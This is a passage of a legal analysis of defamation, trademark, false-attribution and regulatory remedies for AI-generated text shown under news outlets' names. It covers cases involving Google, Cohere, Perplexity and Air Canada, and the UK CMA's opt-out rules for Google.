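The ruling helps platforms more on fault than on disclaimers. A general awareness that the software makes errors does not prove negligence, so a claimant needs to identify something the company should have done. That is fairly easy for a rewritten headline, because the company could compare it with the article before showing it. OpenAI had no article to compare when ChatGPT invented the contents of a lawsuit it had not been able to read. The disclaimers worked because Riehl had seen several of them and had other reasons for doubt, whereas a person who glances at an alert has normally had much less warning.

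A federal judge in Illinois drew this distinction on September 14, 2026, in *Keene v. Google*. James Keene was sentenced to ten years for a drug conspiracy, then helped the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer as a prison informant in exchange for a pardon. Google's AI Overviews allegedly said that he was serving a life sentence, in one version for murdering three women. The overviews cited a Wikipedia page that contained neither claim.

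Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports that Google told the judge ordinary users would not take an Overview as fact because of its disclaimers. The judge did not consider the disclaimer at this stage, because the parties disagreed about whether one had appeared. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim to Go Forward* (2026) quotes his view that someone who types a name into Google wants factual information, "not AI work product". He also thought that links to sources make readers less likely to check, since they suggest that the Overview summarizes those sources. An outlet's icon could have the same effect.

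The judge allowed the claim to proceed on three of four statements. He or she rejected the claim over the statement that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking", probably because it was close enough to his real history.

### Complaints as evidence of fault

Notice does not end Section 230 protection, but where that protection is missing, notice can provide the proof of fault that was lacking in *Walters*. Starbuck wrote to Google's legal department twice before the answers he is suing over appeared, and Adams distinguished *Walters* partly on this ground. Starbuck must eventually show that the people responsible for the output knew it was false or were reckless about whether it was, because American law does not attribute actual malice to a company as a whole. It is unclear who those people are when a model writes the text. The judge would not rule out the legal department, or assume that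 a complaint had to reach a particular engineer.

Keene now makes a similar argument. He complained three times in May and June 2025, and Google allegedly apologized each time and blamed its AI. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a small site's account of the complaint he filed on October 14, reports that in June 2026 an Overview again described him as serving a life sentence. In September, another Overview called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin".

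Google had heard about the life sentence claim a year before, so its return is good evidence that Google either did nothing effective or did not care enough to check. The kingpin line is weaker evidence because it was new, and Google could not have predicted it from a complaint about a different invention. But Google did know that the model was unreliable about this particular man, and a jury might find it reckless to keep generating summaries of his life without a check. *Keene* could therefore establish whether a complaint puts Google on notice only about the specific statement or also about the risk of other false statements on the same subject. Google had not yet answered the amended complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it.

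### Wolf River Electric

*Wolf River Electric v. Google* could test the lower standard of negligence. Wolf River, a Minnesota solar installer with about 200 employees, alleges that an AI Overview reported that the state's attorney general was suing it over its sales practices. The sources Google cited discussed lawsuits in the solar industry, but Wolf River was not a defendant in them, according to *Lawsuit Tests Defamation Law's Application to AI Hallucinations* in Today's General Counsel.

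Wolf River also has evidence of loss, which most claimants lack. On March 5, 2025, a customer who had read the accusation on Google canceled a $150,000 contract despite reassurance from the chief executive. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog that Volokh founded, describes the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones because the plaintiff does not seem to be a public figure and can point to lost business.

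The reported dispute so far has been over which court should hear the case. Google moved it from Minnesota state court to federal court in June 2025. In January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back because Google had missed the deadline for moving it, which was 30 days after it received the $24.7 million figure in March 2025. The ruling did not concern fault or Section 230.

The larger estimates will be difficult to prove. Wolf River must separate the sales it lost because of the Overview from those it lost to competitors or a weak market, and one canceled contract is a very small part of $110 million. The company says it is also entitled to presumed damages, which do not require proof of a specific loss, but on matters of public concern the Supreme Court allows these only if the claimant proves actual malice. An accusation that the attorney general is suing a company for misleading homeowners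 is very probably a matter of public concern. Wolf River may therefore win on negligence but recover only the losses it can trace to readers of the Overview.

A comparable claim in Europe would involve less argument about fault. In England, a defamation claimant does not have to prove carelessness, and the defendant has to prove that the statement was true. But a company must show that the statement caused or is likely to cause it serious financial loss, so the canceled contracts would matter there too. In Germany, Wolf River would have to prove fault to get damages, but not to get an order to stop.

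## What the owner of the displayed name can claim

Defamation law protects the person a statement is about, and Apple's false alerts were about Luigi Mangione, Luke Littler and Rafael Nadal. The BBC could sue only over the implication that it had reported these things. That implication was false and made the BBC look careless, so a defamation claim isn't hopeless, but it would face several obstacles.

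An outlet would probably struggle to win a defamation claim over one wrong darts result. New York courts presume that accusing a professional of a single mistake does not harm their reputation. Under this "single instance rule", the claimant has to prove a specific financial loss, which an outlet could rarely trace to one such error. English law requires serious harm to reputation, which is hard to show when nobody knows how many people saw the alert. A well-known American outlet would probably count as a public figure and have to prove actual malice. Publishers may also hesitate to argue for a broader law of defamation, since they are usually the defendants.

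Trademark law and related claims fit better because they deal with who appears to be behind a product. An outlet can use them even if the text harms nobody's reputation. They don't help Nadal, because the alert carried the BBC's name.

### Three American claims

The Lanham Act, the main American trademark statute, gives the owner of a name three claims that could apply to AI text:

- Trademark infringement means using someone's registered mark without consent in a way that is likely to confuse consumers.
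- False designation of origin covers unregistered names too. It means using a name or symbol in a way that is likely to confuse people about who made a product, or about whether the name's owner approved it.
- Dilution means using a famous mark in a way that is likely to weaken its distinctiveness (blurring) or harm its reputation (tarnishment), even if nobody is confused.

Federal courts in New York apply the same test to trademark infringement and false designation of origin. The claimant must show that it has a valid mark, that the defendant used the mark in commerce without consent, and that the use is likely to confuse people about origin or sponsorship. It doesn't have to prove that the defendant was careless, which makes these claims much easier than an American defamation case. It would be enough for the BBC to show that readers thought it had approved Apple's summaries, even if they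 didn't think its journalists had written them.

A trademark owner can claim dilution without showing confusion, but the general public across the United States must widely recognize the mark. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York applied this requirement to Ziff Davis, which owns PCMag (Stein, 2025, *Opinion & Order*). Ziff Davis had sued OpenAI partly because ChatGPT sometimes credited its brands with inaccurate text. Of the seven marks that Ziff Davis said were famous, Stein let the dilution claim continue only for Mashable. He dismissed it for the other six, including PCMag, because Ziff Davis had described those websites as well known without alleging that the marks were.

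This was mostly a drafting failure. Mashable had 12.9 million visitors a month and the rejected brands had between 3.2 million and 23.9 million, so at least one of them had a larger audience than Mashable. But a site for people who buy computer parts could still struggle to prove that the general public knows its name.

In April 2025 the same judge allowed a dilution claim by the Daily News and other newspapers to proceed. They complained that OpenAI put their names on inaccurate writing, and OpenAI had argued only that the marks were not famous. The lawyer McCarthy, in *A Review of the NYT v. Microsoft AI-Copyright Ruling*, calls the claim "pretty dumb" and expects the newspapers to lose once the judge considers the evidence. He is probably too dismissive, because tarnishment traditionally covers famous names on shoddy goods, and an invented article is shoddy journalism. The newspapers'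 main difficulty may be showing that enough people saw such articles to affect the newspapers' reputations.

### Advance Local Media v. Cohere

The most detailed ruling on false attribution by an AI system comes from a lawsuit against Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models, mainly to businesses. The plaintiffs were 14 publishers, including the Guardian, Forbes, The Atlantic and Politico. Cohere's Command models can look up web pages before answering, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The publishers said that Command copied their articles when retrieval was on. They also said that when users asked for a particular article with retrieval off, Command often made one up and presented it under the publisher's name.

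Advance Local Media's *Publishers' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes a request for an article from the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. Command replied "Here is the article from the Fort Worth Star-Telegram" and gave a text with made-up details. The publishers conceded that Command could lawfully have used the newspaper's name to say that it had no access to the article.

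Cohere asked the court to dismiss the trademark claims before either side had gathered evidence. On November 13, 2025, a federal judge in Manhattan refused (McMahon, 2025, *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*). At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they make a plausible claim.

Cohere first argued that it had not used the marks in commerce, because its customers pay for access to a model, not for any particular answer, and each answer goes to one user. McMahon asked instead whether consumers had seen the marks in connection with a commercial transaction. She found it enough that the publishers' names appeared in a free trial that Cohere offers to win paying customers. She also accepted that invented articles could plausibly draw readers and subscribers away from the publishers.

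Apple and Google could try a similar argument, because a phone owner doesn't pay Apple for any single summary. But Apple advertises its AI features to sell phones, and Google sells advertising in Discover, so the argument would probably fail for them too.

Cohere then argued that confusion was unlikely because the publishers had not named a real customer who was misled, and their own investigators had prompted the examples. New York's federal courts usually weigh eight factors to compare similar marks, including the strength of the claimant's mark, the sophistication of buyers and any actual confusion. McMahon held that the publishers didn't need to address these factors, because Command had used marks indistinguishable from theirs. She also found the investigators' evidence sufficient at this stage. She noted that some of the publishers had publicly licensed their work to other AI companies,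 which made it more plausible that readers would believe an article in Command was genuine. Each licensing deal may therefore strengthen publishers' claims against AI companies that have no deal.

Finally, Cohere relied on nominative fair use, the rule that anyone may use a trademark to refer to its owner's product. A repair shop can say that it fixes Volkswagens, as long as it doesn't suggest that Volkswagen endorses it. Cohere said it had named the newspaper only to identify the article the user wanted. The publishers replied that, by that reasoning, anyone could put Chanel's name on a handbag Chanel had not made. McMahon agreed and doubted that the rule applied, but expressly left the question for later.

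She therefore did not decide whether Cohere broke the law, and Cohere can still dispute how often Command invented articles and whether anyone believed them. Cohere has since filed its answer, and the magistrate judge who handles the exchange of evidence in the OpenAI cases now does so in this case too, according to *Advanced Local Media v. Cohere*, a page on the AI litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies* (Weld, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the publishers to hand over their policies on using AI in their own newsrooms. Cohere may hope to show that the publishers' names do not promise purely human work.

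Either side has until December 18, 2026 to ask for a decision without a trial, under a schedule set in April (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge McMahon issues revised scheduling order in Advanced Local Media v. Cohere*, 2026). A ruling on such a request would be the first in the case based on evidence.

### Britannica and the missing paragraphs

Encyclopædia Britannica and its subsidiary, the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster, sued Perplexity in New York in September 2025. Like Cohere's opponents, they object to invented text under their names. In their *Complaint* (2025), they also object to omissions, a claim closer to the case of rewritten text.

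In one example, a user asked for Britannica's article on quantum physics and then for its exact passages. Perplexity reproduced the sections on quantum mechanics and fundamental forces word for word but, without saying so, skipped numerous paragraphs between them, including those on relativistic mechanics and conservation laws. A reader would have thought Britannica's article had gaps. Britannica says this falsely presents the shortened text as its complete work.

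If a court accepts this theory, an outlet could object to a text that contains nothing false. But the theory may not apply to headlines, because Perplexity had presented its text as exact passages. Readers don't expect a headline or an alert to include the whole article, so Google's omissions misrepresent the article only if they change its meaning.

In March 2026 the same companies sued OpenAI over invented text and undisclosed omissions in ChatGPT's output. Courthouse News reported that the suit also includes a copyright claim over nearly 100,000 articles. *Citation frustration part II*, a commentary by the law firm Reed Smith, notes that the trademark claim does not depend on copying. A company that had paid for every article it trained on could still lose. Britannica also alleges that OpenAI knows ChatGPT makes false attributions, which could increase what OpenAI would have to pay.

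### Altering a work and keeping the maker's name

American courts dealt with altered work shown under its maker's name long before AI. In *Gilliam v. ABC* (1976), the British comedy group Monty Python sued the television network ABC, which had obtained three of the group's programs through the BBC's American distributor. ABC had cut 24 of their 90 minutes to make room for commercials and remove material it thought offensive. A federal appeals court in New York stopped further broadcasts while the case continued. It found that the cuts probably infringed the group's copyright because the group had kept control over changes to its scripts. The judges added that presenting a garbled version as Monty Python's work could violate the Lanham Act.

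The majority doubted that a brief announcement that ABC had edited the programs could undo the impression left by a broadcast, since viewers could not compare it with the original. Judge Murray Gurfein disagreed. He thought the Lanham Act covered false statements about origin and not artistic integrity, so a clear notice would be enough.

The Supreme Court had taken a similar view about goods in *Champion Spark Plug v. Sanders* (1947). A company repaired used spark plugs and resold them with Champion's name still on them. The Court allowed this if the seller clearly marked the plugs as used or repaired, but said that some repairs might be so extensive that the old name would no longer be truthful. Applied to rewritten headlines, the case suggests that a platform may keep the outlet's name if it plainly says that it changed the text. Four words that reverse the article's meaning might be too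 great a change for any label to make the outlet's name truthful.

*Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003) limits *Gilliam*. Dastar copied and edited a television series whose copyright had expired, and sold it as its own. Fox claimed that Dastar had hidden where the series came from. The Supreme Court held that the "origin" of goods means the company that produced the physical goods, not the author of the ideas in them, because otherwise authors could use trademark law to get around the time limits on copyright.

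Dastar put its own name on Fox's work, which lawyers call reverse passing off. In the AI cases, the platform puts the outlet's name on work the platform produced, which is ordinary passing off. McMahon held that *Dastar* does not prevent claims of ordinary passing off.

A platform could still cite a Chicago appeals court's 2016 decision about pubs that played unauthorized copies of karaoke tracks, which showed the maker's trademark on screen. The court held that customers saw the mark as part of the content and were not confused about who had made the copies. Google could argue the same about Discover, since everyone knows Google runs it. But the case seems a poor fit for false text, because the karaoke maker had produced the songs under its mark, while PCMag never produced Google's headline.

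### The PCMag headline, element by element

Google rewrote the headline of an accurate PCMag story as "US reverses foreign drone ban", which was false. The table compares this headline with the invented Star-Telegram article under the test for false designation of origin. No court has ruled on the headline.

| Question | Invented Star-Telegram article | Google's headline for PCMag |
|---|---|---|
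| Is there a valid mark? | Yes, and Cohere did not dispute it | Yes, PCMAG is a registered trademark |
| Did the platform use it in commerce? | Plausibly, since the names appeared in a free trial | Probably, since Google shows the name on cards in a feed that carries advertising |
| Did the owner consent? | No | To appearing in search and Discover, but not to this headline |
| Are readers likely to be confused? | Yes, because Command said it was the newspaper's article | Quite possibly, because the picture and the link are PCMag's |
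| Is any part of the attribution true? | No, the newspaper never published the text | Yes, PCMag wrote the linked article |

PCMag's main problem is in the last row of the table. The name on the card correctly identifies whose article readers will open, and Google needs some way to tell them. Google can therefore make a respectable argument for nominative fair use, which Cohere could not. If PCMag had complained about the icon alone, it would almost certainly lose.

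PCMag would have to argue that readers take its name to identify the source of the headline as well. The card's design supports that argument, because a headline above an outlet's name normally comes from that outlet. A caption in Hollister says the false headline is "not PCMag's fault", and PC Gamer's *Google's toying with nonsense AI-made headlines on articles like ours* asks readers not to blame the magazine for clickbait. These remarks show that journalists expect confusion, but a court would want evidence from readers.

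A survey that showed people the card could supply evidence of confusion. It would need a control group that saw the same card with a clear line saying that Google's AI wrote the headline. The difference in confusion between the groups would measure the design's effect. American courts have often treated a difference of about 15 percentage points or more as support for a claim.

Google would answer that the line "+11" shows that the headline covers a group of articles, but probably few readers infer that from a plus sign. Google could also say that any confusion ends when a reader opens the article and sees the real headline, but many people never open it.

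PCMag's claim for false designation depends on readers being mistaken about who wrote the headline, so in theory it covers every headline that Google writes under PCMag's name, even an accurate one. In practice a judge would see little harm in an accurate headline. If Google clearly signed a false headline about drones, readers would be misled about drones but not about PCMag, and PCMag would have no such claim.

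The claim would probably survive a motion to dismiss, since its allegations would resemble those in *Cohere*, but the result at trial is uncertain. Even if PCMag won, it might receive little money, because one headline rarely causes a measurable loss. It would do better to ask for a court order, because under the Lanham Act courts have presumed since 2020 that a claimant who proves infringement will suffer harm that money can't repair. The order would most likely require Google to make clear who writes its headlines.

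Copyright law would help PCMag even less. It protects an outlet's wording, and Google's headline was false because it departed from what PCMag wrote. Short headlines usually have no copyright protection in the United States anyway.

### Altered quotations

Alterations matter more inside quotation marks, because readers take a quotation as a record of what someone said. In the leading American case, *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson said that many of the quotations in a profile of him by the journalist Janet Malcolm were not his words. One had him saying that colleagues considered him an "intellectual gigolo", a phrase that did not appear in Malcolm's tape recordings.

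The Supreme Court recognized that a false quotation can hurt someone by making them look arrogant or foolish, even if it makes no factual claim. But it did not treat every deliberate change as a knowing falsehood, since journalists routinely tidy up what people say. A public figure has to show that the change materially altered the meaning. Masson's case went to trial, and in 1994 a jury found for Malcolm.

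By this standard, Gemini's changes to the Radio France quotation about Elon Musk were probably too small to matter. Gemini did more harm by failing to identify the program as satire, but that did not alter the quoted words. *Masson* is also a defamation case, so it helps a misquoted journalist only if the misquotation damages their reputation.

### False attribution and passing off in Britain

British law gives people such a right for whole works. Under section 84 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a person may object when someone falsely presents a literary work as theirs. They don't have to show that the work is bad or that anyone thinks less of them.

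In *Clark v Associated Newspapers* (1998), the judge held that a notice contradicting a false attribution must be as bold and compelling as the attribution itself. Alan Clark was a Conservative politician famous for his published diaries. The Evening Standard, a London newspaper, ran a parody called "Alan Clark's Secret Election Diary" with his photograph at the top. An introduction in smaller type named the real writer, Peter Bradshaw, and explained that he was imagining Clark's entries. The judge found that the introduction did not meet the standard, and Clark won on both false attribution and passing off.

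Many newspaper readers evidently noticed Clark's name and photograph and skipped the introduction, though they had far longer to look than someone glancing at a phone. Apple's first version, which put a small symbol beside the BBC's icon, would probably fail the same test. The current line, "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", has a much better chance of passing because it appears with the text.

Section 84 has two weaknesses against platforms. It covers literary works, and many four-word lines would not qualify, although English courts have accepted that some newspaper headlines do. It also treats text sent over the internet more leniently than printed copies, making the sender liable only if they knew, or had reason to believe, that the attribution was false. Apple could deny this for the Mangione alert but not so easily for the alerts about Littler and Nadal, which came three weeks after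 the BBC complained.

Passing off has no such requirement. The claimant must prove goodwill (its business's power to attract customers), a misrepresentation that leads the public to connect the defendant's goods or services with the claimant, and damage. The BBC's goodwill is beyond doubt. To show misrepresentation, it would need evidence that a substantial number of readers thought it was responsible for the text.

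In *Associated Newspapers v Insert Media* (1991), the Court of Appeal stopped a company from arranging for advertising leaflets to be inserted into the Daily Mail and its sister papers without the publisher's permission. Readers would have assumed that the publisher had accepted the leaflets. Apple's summary is similar because Apple put its own material where readers expect only what the publisher has approved. It is arguably worse because it also hid the original alerts.

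The British right most like the one in *Gilliam* generally lets authors object to distorted versions of their work. It is of little use to journalists because Parliament excluded works made to report current events.

### Invented quotations in Germany

German law protects what a person has said as part of the general right of personality. In the *Soraya* case, a magazine published an invented interview with the former wife of the Shah of Iran. The courts awarded her 15,000 marks, and in 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the award. The magazine had harmed her by making her appear to talk about her private life when she had chosen not to.

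The Constitutional Court extended this protection to distorted quotations in 1980, after a television commentator misquoted the novelist Heinrich Böll while linking him to terrorism. It held that anyone who quotes a person must keep to what that person said. If a remark is ambiguous, the speaker can demand that others present their reading of it as an interpretation. This rule is stricter than *Masson*, which lets a publisher rely on a rational interpretation of an ambiguous remark as long as the interpretation isn't in quotation marks. The German rule is especially hard to apply to AI answers because they often merge quotation and paraphrase.

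A journalist whom a chatbot credited with an invented article, as happened at the Guardian in 2023, would therefore have a good claim in Germany without proving damage to their reputation. The outlet's position is weaker because German courts give companies a right of personality mainly to protect their standing in business. The outlet can also rely on trademark law and on the law against misleading commercial practices. After the Berlin perfume ruling, it would have to explain why a platform uses a trademark for its own business when it puts the outlet's icon above its own text, but not when it names a perfume in an answer. The difference is that an icon beside a headline tells readers where the headline came from.

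### When the owner agrees to the use

Most of these claims disappear if the outlet has agreed to the use of its name. Advance Local Media notes that several of the publishers suing Cohere have licensed their articles to its competitors, with rules about how their brands appear. The BBC has now approved a similar arrangement with Siri AI, so readers who assume it approved are correct. If Siri AI misstates a BBC report, the BBC's claim will probably depend on its contract with Apple.

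An outlet therefore has to negotiate for protections that the law would otherwise provide. Reed Smith recommends that companies buying AI tools secure control over attribution, a right to have text taken down, and a promise that the AI company will cover trademark claims over invented attributions. The same terms suit publishers that license their names, as does a duty to correct errors.

American publishers have another reason to insist on control. A trademark owner who lets others use a mark without supervising quality can lose the rights to it, on the theory that the mark no longer gives consumers any information. If an outlet licensed its name for AI summaries and never checked them, a future defendant could argue that the outlet had lost its trademark rights.

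Consent also has to cover what the platform does. The BBC's American distributor gave ABC permission to edit the Monty Python programs, but it could not grant rights that the group had kept. Similarly, a license to quote and link to articles may not allow a platform to write new headlines for them.

Outlets can't easily assess the terms of some offers. Perplexity's program for publishers promises them a share of revenue when an answer refers to their work, but Encyclopædia Britannica says that Perplexity has not published the percentage. When Perplexity approached Britannica in May 2025, it would not discuss details without a confidentiality agreement. Britannica did not sign one and sued four months later.

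The position is different when the company whose name appears also runs the AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. It suggested to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy.

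The tribunal rejected both arguments because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and a customer had no reason to trust one page of the site more than another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

An outlet that puts an AI summary tool on its own website is in Air Canada's position, even if another company supplies the model. It chose the tool, displays the answers under its own name and can switch it off. The BBC could do none of this with Apple's summaries in 2024. A licensed answer in Siri AI falls in between, since the BBC has agreed to the use of its name but Apple still writes and displays the text. A person falsely described in such an answer could rely on *Moffatt* to pursue Apple, which runs the service. To hold the BBC responsible as well,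 that person would probably need to show that the contract gave it real control over the answers. The control that protects an outlet's trademark could therefore also expose it to a lawsuit.

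## Complaints, corrections and the power to opt out

Few outlets have a contract that covers what a platform may write under their name. The others can complain after an error or, if the platform allows it, keep their articles out of its AI features. Google began letting outlets opt out only in June 2026, when a British regulator required it.

### Finding the text and proving it

Platforms don't send outlets a copy of what their AI writes. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) describes new, separate reports for Search and Discover, but they only count how often a site's pages appeared in AI features. An outlet might learn that an article appeared 40,000 times on British phones in one day, but not what the AI wrote about it. The reports also leave out any article the AI invented, because the outlet has no page for it.

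Outlets therefore often rely on readers to tell them. In 2023 the Guardian learned that ChatGPT had invented one of its articles when a researcher wrote to ask where the piece had gone. The journalist named as its author didn't remember it but thought it sounded plausible, and colleagues searched the paper's systems for it. They worked out what had happened because the researcher had mentioned using ChatGPT.

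The outlet then has to prove what appeared. Google told the Italian communications regulator that its AI answers can vary with the time, the context and the user's personalization settings, according to AGCOM's *Delibera n. 104/26/CONS* (2026). An employee who checks a complaint may therefore see an accurate answer. A screenshot is some evidence, but it is easy to fake. In 2025 a fabricated picture of a new Google reporting tool circulated until a Google employee debunked it, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*.

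A careful outlet would record the whole screen, including its own name and any AI notice, and note the time, search terms, device and country. It could ask a second person to repeat the search, but nobody can reproduce an Apple alert or, usually, a Discover card.

### Who corrects it, and who hears about it

Complaint channels lead to different outcomes. Google's AI Overviews have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and Google told the British regulator that the large volume of this feedback helps it fix systematic problems. But a click does not open a case that someone has to answer. Legal forms do, though the process is slow, as the Munich publishers found. Large outlets can contact the company's press office, as the BBC did with Apple, or write to a senior executive.

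Only the platform can change the AI text. The outlet has nothing to correct, because its own article was right. Google does advise site owners on how to have their content represented accurately in AI answers, which leaves part of the work with them. The platform can delete or block a text, but its model then generates new text that can repeat the error. James Keene's lawsuit alleges that a false claim about him came back a year after he had complained.

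Readers who saw the error are usually not told about it. Under Article 32 of the EU's Digital Services Act, an online marketplace that discovers it has carried an illegal product must tell the people who bought it in the previous six months, if it has their contact details. No similar rule covers a false headline. Google could often notify readers, because many people use Discover while signed in, and a correction could appear in the same feed. Apple doesn't know who saw what, so the phone itself would have to notify them.

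### Notices under Article 16

Article 16 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let anyone report illegal content electronically, through a mechanism that is easy to find and use. The mechanism must make it possible to send a notice with:

- an explanation of why the content is illegal;
- its exact location, such as a web address, and further details where the host needs them to find it;
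- the sender's name and email address, except in reports of child sexual abuse;
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete.

The host must confirm that it received the notice, decide in a timely, diligent and objective way, and tell the sender what it decided and how to challenge the decision. If a diligent host could tell from the notice that the item is illegal, without a detailed legal examination, the law treats the host as knowing about that item. The host must then act quickly or lose its safe harbor.

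AI text fits this procedure badly. A summary on someone's phone has no web address, so the person sending the notice has to describe it and hope the platform can find it. The text also has to be illegal, and a false headline about drone policy isn't illegal just because it's false. PCMag would have to argue that Google's use of its name infringed a trademark or misled consumers, and that question needs a detailed legal examination. Rafael Nadal could write a much simpler notice about a false statement about his private life.

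Article 16 also may not apply at all. It binds hosting services, lawyers have not settled whether a search engine is one, and Google wrote the headline itself. But if Google claims a host's safe harbor for its headlines, it should also accept a host's duty to process notices about them. Either way, an outlet benefits from sending a notice in this form, because it establishes when the platform learned of the problem.

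### The poll beside the Guardian's story

In October 2023 Microsoft's news service, Microsoft Start, republished under license a Guardian story about Lilie James, a 21-year-old woman found dead at a school in Sydney. Microsoft's software placed a poll beside the story, under the heading "Insights from AI", asking readers whether she had died by murder, accident or suicide. Many readers blamed the Guardian, and one wanted the paper to sack the reporter named on the story, who had nothing to do with the poll.

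Anna Bateson, chief executive of the Guardian Media Group, wrote to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, that the poll was potentially distressing for the family and had done significant damage to the paper's reputation. The Guardian had already asked Microsoft not to apply experimental AI to its journalism. Bateson now wanted an assurance that Microsoft would use such AI on its journalism only with the paper's approval, and that it would always tell readers when AI had produced material shown beside a news outlet's work. She also asked for a note in which Microsoft took full responsibility for the poll.

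Microsoft switched off its polls on all news articles, said this poll should not have appeared beside such a story, and promised to investigate. It did not publicly offer the Guardian a right of approval. Readers' hostile comments stayed online after the poll was removed, so the main correction readers got was the Guardian's own report about its complaint.

The complaint was quick and fairly successful, much more so than the BBC's complaint to Apple. But few outlets can write to the president of Microsoft, and few AI errors are this shocking. The poll contained no false statement, so a rule about accuracy would not have applied. Its heading mentioned AI, yet readers still blamed the paper, which fits the suspicion that a notice has to name the company to shift the blame.

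### What publishers and broadcasters have asked for

In May 2025 the EBU and WAN-IFRA, a global association of news publishers, made five joint demands under the title "News Integrity in the Age of AI". They want AI companies to obtain permission before using news content, recognize its value fairly, make the original source apparent and accessible, draw on a range of outlets, and work with the media on standards of safety, accuracy and transparency. The last demand comes closest to addressing false text under an outlet's name, but it would require only talks. None of the five would give an outlet a right to a correction.

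Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), consulted on rules for Google. In response, Guardian Media Group and Impress, a press regulator, asked for a process that would let publishers get misattributed content corrected. Guardian Media Group also asked for ongoing outside audits. The News Media Association, which represents British news publishers, wanted data that would help publishers spot violations.

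### The British rules for Google

In October 2025 the CMA found that Google has "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to impose rules on the company. It imposed its first such rule on June 3, 2026. The binding text is the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*.

Google must let publishers withhold their content from AI model training and from grounding, which means drawing on web pages to compose or check an answer. It may not push a site down its ordinary search results for opting out, and it must give publishers data on how people engage with their content in AI features. Most of these rules took effect on December 3, 2026, but Google has until March 3, 2027 to offer an opt-out for single pages. The rules protect publishers anywhere in the world, but only for AI text shown to people in the UK.

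Google must take "reasonable steps" to credit publishers' content clearly and accurately and to give readers a clear way to reach it. It may weigh this duty against the user's experience, the look of the page and the variety of sources. The duty covers content that Google's crawler collected, so it is doubtful whether it covers an article that the publisher never wrote.

The rules on factual accuracy are weaker. Google has to publicly explain how it ensures and measures the factuality of its AI features.

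The CMA accepts in its *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* that such features cannot always be completely accurate. It had at first also expected Google to supply figures on factuality. According to its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA dropped this expectation because the figures could reveal sensitive information to rivals, and because it had seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than comparable services. The second reason is unconvincing, since the figures would show whether Google is less accurate. Google's Gemini had also done worst in the EBU's test, although that test didn't cover AI Overviews.

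The CMA rejected the correction process too. It thought that Google could be obliged to act on complaints from a material fraction of several billion websites, and that the thumbs buttons might resolve publishers' concerns. Google only has to explain how publishers can flag wrong or missing attribution. The CMA was less worried about the burden in its separate rules on ranking. Its *Fair ranking CR notice* requires Google to offer dispute settlement to publishers it has manually excluded from its search index. That is a much smaller group, but the CMA could have limited a correction process similarly, for instance to news outlets whose own article contradicts the AI text.

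The CMA considers that an outlet that remains unhappy can withdraw the affected pages. Google had told the CMA that this would not fix systematic errors, because its AI does not give the same answer every time.

### What opting out costs

Site owners can opt out of Google's AI features with a switch in Search Console. The switch covers a whole site, or a section that the owner has registered separately, and sites are included by default. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* warns that sites that opt out will get no traffic or impressions from these features.

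Opting out may also remove an outlet from some Top Stories rows, the news links that Google has long shown in ordinary results and now sometimes puts inside an AI Overview. NewzDash, which sells tracking data to publishers, found Top Stories inside an AI Overview in 15.5% of the American results with Top Stories that it tracked and 17.46% of the British ones, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*. NewzDash did not publish its sample sizes. Its founder expects outlets that opt out to disappear from the rows inside AI Overviews, but Google has not confirmed this.

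Publishers that opt out may also miss out on licensing deals. Google reportedly threatened to exclude them from its pilot AI deals (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*). The British rules probably allow this, because the CMA's notes let Google negotiate agreements about the use of the controls.

Opting out does not bring back the readers an outlet has lost to AI Overviews. In a randomized experiment with 1,065 people using Chrome on desktop computers, the overviews cut clicks to publishers by 39.8%, PPC Land reports. Google can still put an overview above the link of an outlet that has opted out, written from other sites' pages and linking to them. Outlets might gain if they all opted out together, but each has a reason to stay in while the others leave. Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, two academics, argue that an opt-out is ineffective for reasons like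 this. The CMA expects it to strengthen publishers in negotiations and has promised further measures if needed.

Publishers could not weigh all this properly in the summer of 2026 because Google reported impressions but not clicks. The British rules now require click data.

Opting out is too broad and too slow a remedy for false text. Until single-page controls arrive, an outlet has to opt out a whole site or section because of one bad summary. A change generally takes a few days to take effect, according to Google's help page, and by then most of a news story's readers have already read it.

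### Rewrites that opting out does not reach

Several kinds of AI text can still carry the outlet's name:

- **Text drawn from other sites.** Google warns that such text may resemble the excluded site's material. If another site misreports a PCMag story, an AI answer can still repeat the mistake and mention PCMag.
- **Titles in ordinary search results.** The control covers AI features, and a rewritten title on a normal link, like those Google tested in March 2026, doesn't seem to be one.
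- **Invented articles.** Google doesn't have to remove content from models that it has already trained, and a model can invent an article without having read the outlet at all.
- **Other companies' products.** The British rules bind only Google, so they do nothing about Apple's alerts.

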